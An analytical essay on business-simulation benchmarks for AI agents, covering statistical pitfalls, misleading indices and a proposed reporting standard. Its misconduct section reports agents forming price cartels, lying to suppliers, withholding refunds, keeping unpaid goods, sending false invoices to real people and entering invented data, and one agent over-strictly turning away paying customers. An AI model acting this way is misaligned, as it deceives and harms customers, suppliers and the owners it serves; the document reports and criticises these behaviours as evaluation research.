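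Zheng and colleagues tested only one set of twenty models, so their results can't show how much the ranking would change with different rivals. Results from other markets suggest it could change a lot. In Bichler and colleagues' price competition, agents that saw only summaries competed away nearly all their profit when they faced one another, but one of them took most of the profit against a rival that saw full records.

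### Scores from a market with one seller

The solo version of Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem because a better model doesn't change the scores of older ones. The difficulties come from the simulation, in which suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. These ten models topped Andon Labs' leaderboard in late September 2026, with scores averaged over five runs.

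| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 ± 1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 ± 787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 ± 1,367 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 ± 1,346 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 ± 373 |

GPT-6 Sol, which Andon Labs tested at about the same time, would come second with $14,428.

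The ranges affect how far the ranking can be trusted. They could be standard deviations, which describe the spread between runs, or standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of the average. With five runs, a standard error is less than half the standard deviation. Either way, the $245 gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 is too small to rank them. Astra's $4,333 lead over Opus 5 is about four times its standard error if the ranges are standard deviations, which would be convincing, but only 1.8 times if they are standard errors.

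A solo score can also be compared with a fixed reference point. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make $63,000, and Astra's balance is about a quarter of that. To set a similar figure for Market-Bench, someone would first have to specify the other nineteen sellers.

But a solo score doesn't measure how an agent copes with rivals, and rankings sometimes change when agents compete. Opus 5 made more than GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone, but finished slightly behind it in the July Arena games. Grok 4.7 outscored Opus 5.5 in solo runs, but lost to it by $164 in the September games. Blockchain.News's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relays Sam Altman's report that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena, although Opus 4.7's solo average is about $3,400 higher. Altman heads OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.5, so he has an interest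 in the result.

These reversals are weak evidence that rankings depend on the opponents. The two margins in the Arena are small enough to be luck, and going from one machine to three changes other things besides the opponents. A better test would put the same two agents into several shared markets and vary only their opponents.

### How a small difference in skill grows

Even with fixed rivals, the size of a profit gap is a poor measure of the gap in skill. Suppose two sellers bid for the same stock in every step, and the higher bidder gets all of it. One judges the market slightly better and bids 51 on average, while the other bids 50. Their bids are normally distributed around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The first seller then wins 76 percent of the auctions and the second 24 percent, so the all-or-nothing rule turns a 2 percent difference in average bids into a threefold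 difference in wins.

If the winner's funds grow by 15 percent and the loser's stay the same, a seller that wins with probability p can expect to multiply its funds over T steps by

(1 + 0.15p)ᵀ

After six steps, the first seller has an expected profit of 91 on every 100 it started with and the second has 24, a ratio of almost four to one. After thirty steps, the ratio would be thirteen to one if both could still find stock to buy. The ratio grows with the length of the run, even though the sellers' skills stay the same.

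Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 22 times as much as the median seller in Market-Bench, but this does not show that it was 22 times as good at anything. A model that narrowly loses its auctions could earn much more with a slightly better bid, so a small improvement to the median model might close much of the gap.

### What an average leaves out

An average over runs can also make an unreliable agent look better than a reliable one. Suppose agent X finishes four runs with 14,000 and the fifth with 50, while agent Y finishes all five with 10,000. X has the higher average, at 11,210, but one of its five businesses nearly failed.

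A geometric mean multiplies the five results and takes the fifth root. It stays at 10,000 for Y and drops to about 4,500 for X, because one very low result pulls the product down. Andon Labs offers both kinds of mean on its Vending-Bench 2 page. Neither mean can replace the five results. The geometric mean, for example, is zero if a single run ends at zero, however well the others went.

### Scores that favor doing little

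Zheng and colleagues also measure how well each agent manages its shop, but two of their measures can make an agent that hardly trades look good. One is the order stability index, which is higher when orders and sales are steady. Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 0.796 on it without selling anything, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.777.

The second is the inventory efficiency index:

units sold over the run / (units sold over the run + average units in stock)

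A seller that sells 16 units and holds an average of one in stock scores 0.94, while one that sells 1,000 and holds an average of 160 scores 0.86. Hunyuan A13B had the highest score in the experiment, 0.941, with a profit of 298, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.645 with a profit of 26,104. The index is zero for an agent with no sales and jumps as soon as the agent sells a few units.

The index also rises with the length of the run, because it uses total sales but average stock. A shop that always holds ten units and sells ten per step scores 0.50 after one step, 0.86 after six and 0.98 after sixty.

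Zheng and colleagues warn that both indices can mislead and recommend reading them alongside bid efficiency, fill rate and stockout rate. They don't always follow this advice themselves. They credit DeepSeek V3.2 with "high operational stability" for its score of 0.829, but the model served only 1.3 percent of the demand directed at it.

### Fifteen real businesses that lost money

An agent that does nothing can score better on profit than active agents that lose money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three models each started five businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test began on November 30, 2026 and lasted 77 hours. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents chose what to sell, but they had to deliver within 24 hours, give refunds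 easily and send no unsolicited sales messages.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

All fifteen businesses lost money, so an agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten all three models. The model that sold nothing ranked first. Astra spent about $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule very strictly.

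Andon Labs says Astra worked out that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese news item on the results, reports that Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The pessimism was correct for these 77 hours, but a ranking by profit doesn't distinguish an agent that studies a market and rightly stays out from one that would stay out of any market.

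Fable may have been closer to running a viable business than its second place suggests. Its revenue and losses imply that it spent about $1,711 across the five businesses and earned back 41 percent of that. Of the people who clicked on its advertisements, 1.7 percent bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. At 4 percent, with the same clicks and revenue per sale, Fable would have taken in about $1,640 and finished first, with a loss of around $14 per business before any extra cost of serving the additional customers.

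Five businesses per model is also a very small sample. Four of Astra's five businesses lost less than any of Fable's, and Astra's did better in 21 of the 25 possible pairings of one business from each model. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about 10 percent of the time. Half of Fable's total loss came from one funeral-program business, which made two sales and lost $503.

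A profit figure is hard to interpret unless you know what an idle agent would earn in the same market. In MMM-Bench, an idle agent would come first. In Market-Bench, it would tie with Qwen3 30B-A3B, ahead of only one model. In Vending-Bench 2, it would spend all of its $500 on the daily fee.

The cost of running the model can also change the result, but MMM-Bench leaves it out. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on model fees, so counting only business expenses would have missed most of the loss. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight.

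The fees matter less in Vending-Bench 2, where a simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting the fees narrows Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381, if one treats simulated dollars as real.

### Profit from misconduct

An agent can also raise its profit by cheating the people it deals with. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. A cartel is an agreement among sellers to keep prices up. It raises every member's profits at the customers' expense, so one model's willingness to collude can also improve its rivals' scores.

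TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. At one point it recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It refunded customers $8.54 over the six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by leaving refund requests unanswered, with no clear penalty.

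The difference is about $108 a game, which is small compared with final balances of around $7,000. Lying to suppliers may be worth more. In one solo run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had already refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price, which would save $350 on a thousand sodas.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This rule excludes ordinary mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices. By that standard, all three models in the September test lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes, and it refused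 most refunds. Opus 5.5 refused refunds too, but it considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

Some models scored high without these tactics, so misconduct is evidently not necessary to do well in this market. GPT-6 Astra has the best solo score of any model and never lied. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and still reached the top ten.

Dishonesty is not enough for a high profit either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a model that lied about a competing quote, planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies, and formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Its successor, Fable 5.1, averaged only $5,422 in the solo test. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 of work it had not done. It collected nothing, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

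It is less clear whether better conduct reduces a given model's profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels than earlier models, showed none of their deception, and earned less. But Opus 4.8 also did worse on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test that Andon Labs lists under robotics, so it may have earned less because it was a weaker agent. A direct test would be to run the same model twice, once with the usual suppliers and once with suppliers that ignore any quote they can't check. The drop in profit would be an estimate of how much the model had earned by lying.

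The fact that these agents were playing a game is a partial defense of any single model, but it doesn't explain the differences between models. Models in Vending-Bench 2 are told that they will be judged "solely on your bank account balance", and a model may take this as permission to bluff. Yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol had the same goal, and only Sol lied. Qwen 3.8 also wasn't only playing a game, since its invoices went to real people.

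### What a market benchmark should report

Most of these problems would be easier to detect if benchmarks published more than average profit. Here is a minimum reporting standard for benchmarks that use a shared market.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| The result of every run | An average can hide failed runs, and readers need the separate results to judge whether a gap is luck |
| Results against several sets of opponents | A strategy that wins against weak bidders may earn nothing against strong ones |
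| A market filled with copies of one model | The copies are equally able, so their spread shows how large a gap can arise without any difference in ability |
| A simple rule-based seller and an idle one | Beating other language models means little if a few lines of code would do better |
| The share of actions that were valid | A model that makes formatting errors needs a different remedy from one that bids badly |
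| Profit per step as well as final wealth | The same total can come from steady earnings, compounding or one lucky step |
| A record of conduct | Two agents with equal profits may have treated customers and suppliers very differently |

The organizers could vary each model's opponents with about the same number of model calls by replacing ten runs of twenty sellers with twenty runs of ten randomly chosen sellers. They would have to halve the supply and the number of buyers in each run to keep goods equally scarce. Each model would then face many combinations of rivals, and the organizers could see whether it did well against most of them or only a few.

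Reporting every run would also discourage readers from treating near-ties as a ranking. In Market-Bench, it would take tens of thousands of runs to show that GPT-4o's lead of 54 over Phi-4 wasn't due to chance, if the two models' profits vary independently from step to step by as much as their risk-adjusted returns imply.

The rule-based seller may be the most informative addition. In Market-Bench, it could stock a twentieth of the supplier's quantity of each good, rounded down, and charge 25% more than the reserve price. It would replace whatever it sold by bidding one above the reserve price. A full set of stock would cost 12,546, well within its starting funds. If all its bids won and all its goods sold, it would make about 18,500 over six steps and finish third. If it sold only half as much, it would finish fifth. Its bids might lose or its rivals might undercut it, and the only way to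 find out is to run it. But roughly half of the supplier's goods seem not to have been sold to buyers in the original experiment, so the seller might well have been able to get stock.

AI-Work included two fixed policies of this kind, and both earned more than Llama 4 Maverick. Without them, Maverick's last place would have shown only that it was worse than seven other language models.

A record of an agent's conduct needs to define the behaviors it counts. Andon Labs' rule for what counts as a lie is a good model because another team could apply it to the same logs. Similar rules could cover agreements on price, refunds owed but not paid, and goods kept without payment. The record should also include restraint, because profit alone would not distinguish an agent that invents information from one that refuses to. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms,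 while Fable 5.2 refused to enter one.

### What an owner would want to know

There are good reasons to keep final wealth as the main score. A business owner cares more about profit than about a high stability index. Final wealth also reflects skills that a benchmark's designers did not think to measure, and an agent can't easily raise it through activity that achieves nothing.

These reasons support reporting profit more strongly than they support reporting profit alone. An owner choosing an agent wants to know what it will earn in a future market, and past profit against one set of opponents is a poor guide to that because future rivals may be different. Most owners also run only one business, so their result may be far from the average of ten. Agent X, with four good runs and one near-failure, might suit an investor who can spread money over many shops, while agent Y would suit someone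 with a single shop and a loan to repay.

The length of the test also matters. A simulated year ends before angry customers can do much lasting damage, and 77 hours is too short for most investments in a new business to pay off. An owner who wanted only to keep $1,000 safe for three days would choose Astra or no agent, but one who wanted customers might reasonably prefer Fable, despite its larger loss.

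A simulated balance differs most from an owner's real wealth when the agent engages in misconduct. A Vending-Bench agent keeps the gains from a cartel and pays no fine, and its complaints channel sends only an automatic reply. A real owner could face an antitrust case, refund claims and suppliers who refuse to deal with the business again. Even someone who cared only about money would want to see the agent's record of conduct, because those costs could arrive after the benchmark ends.
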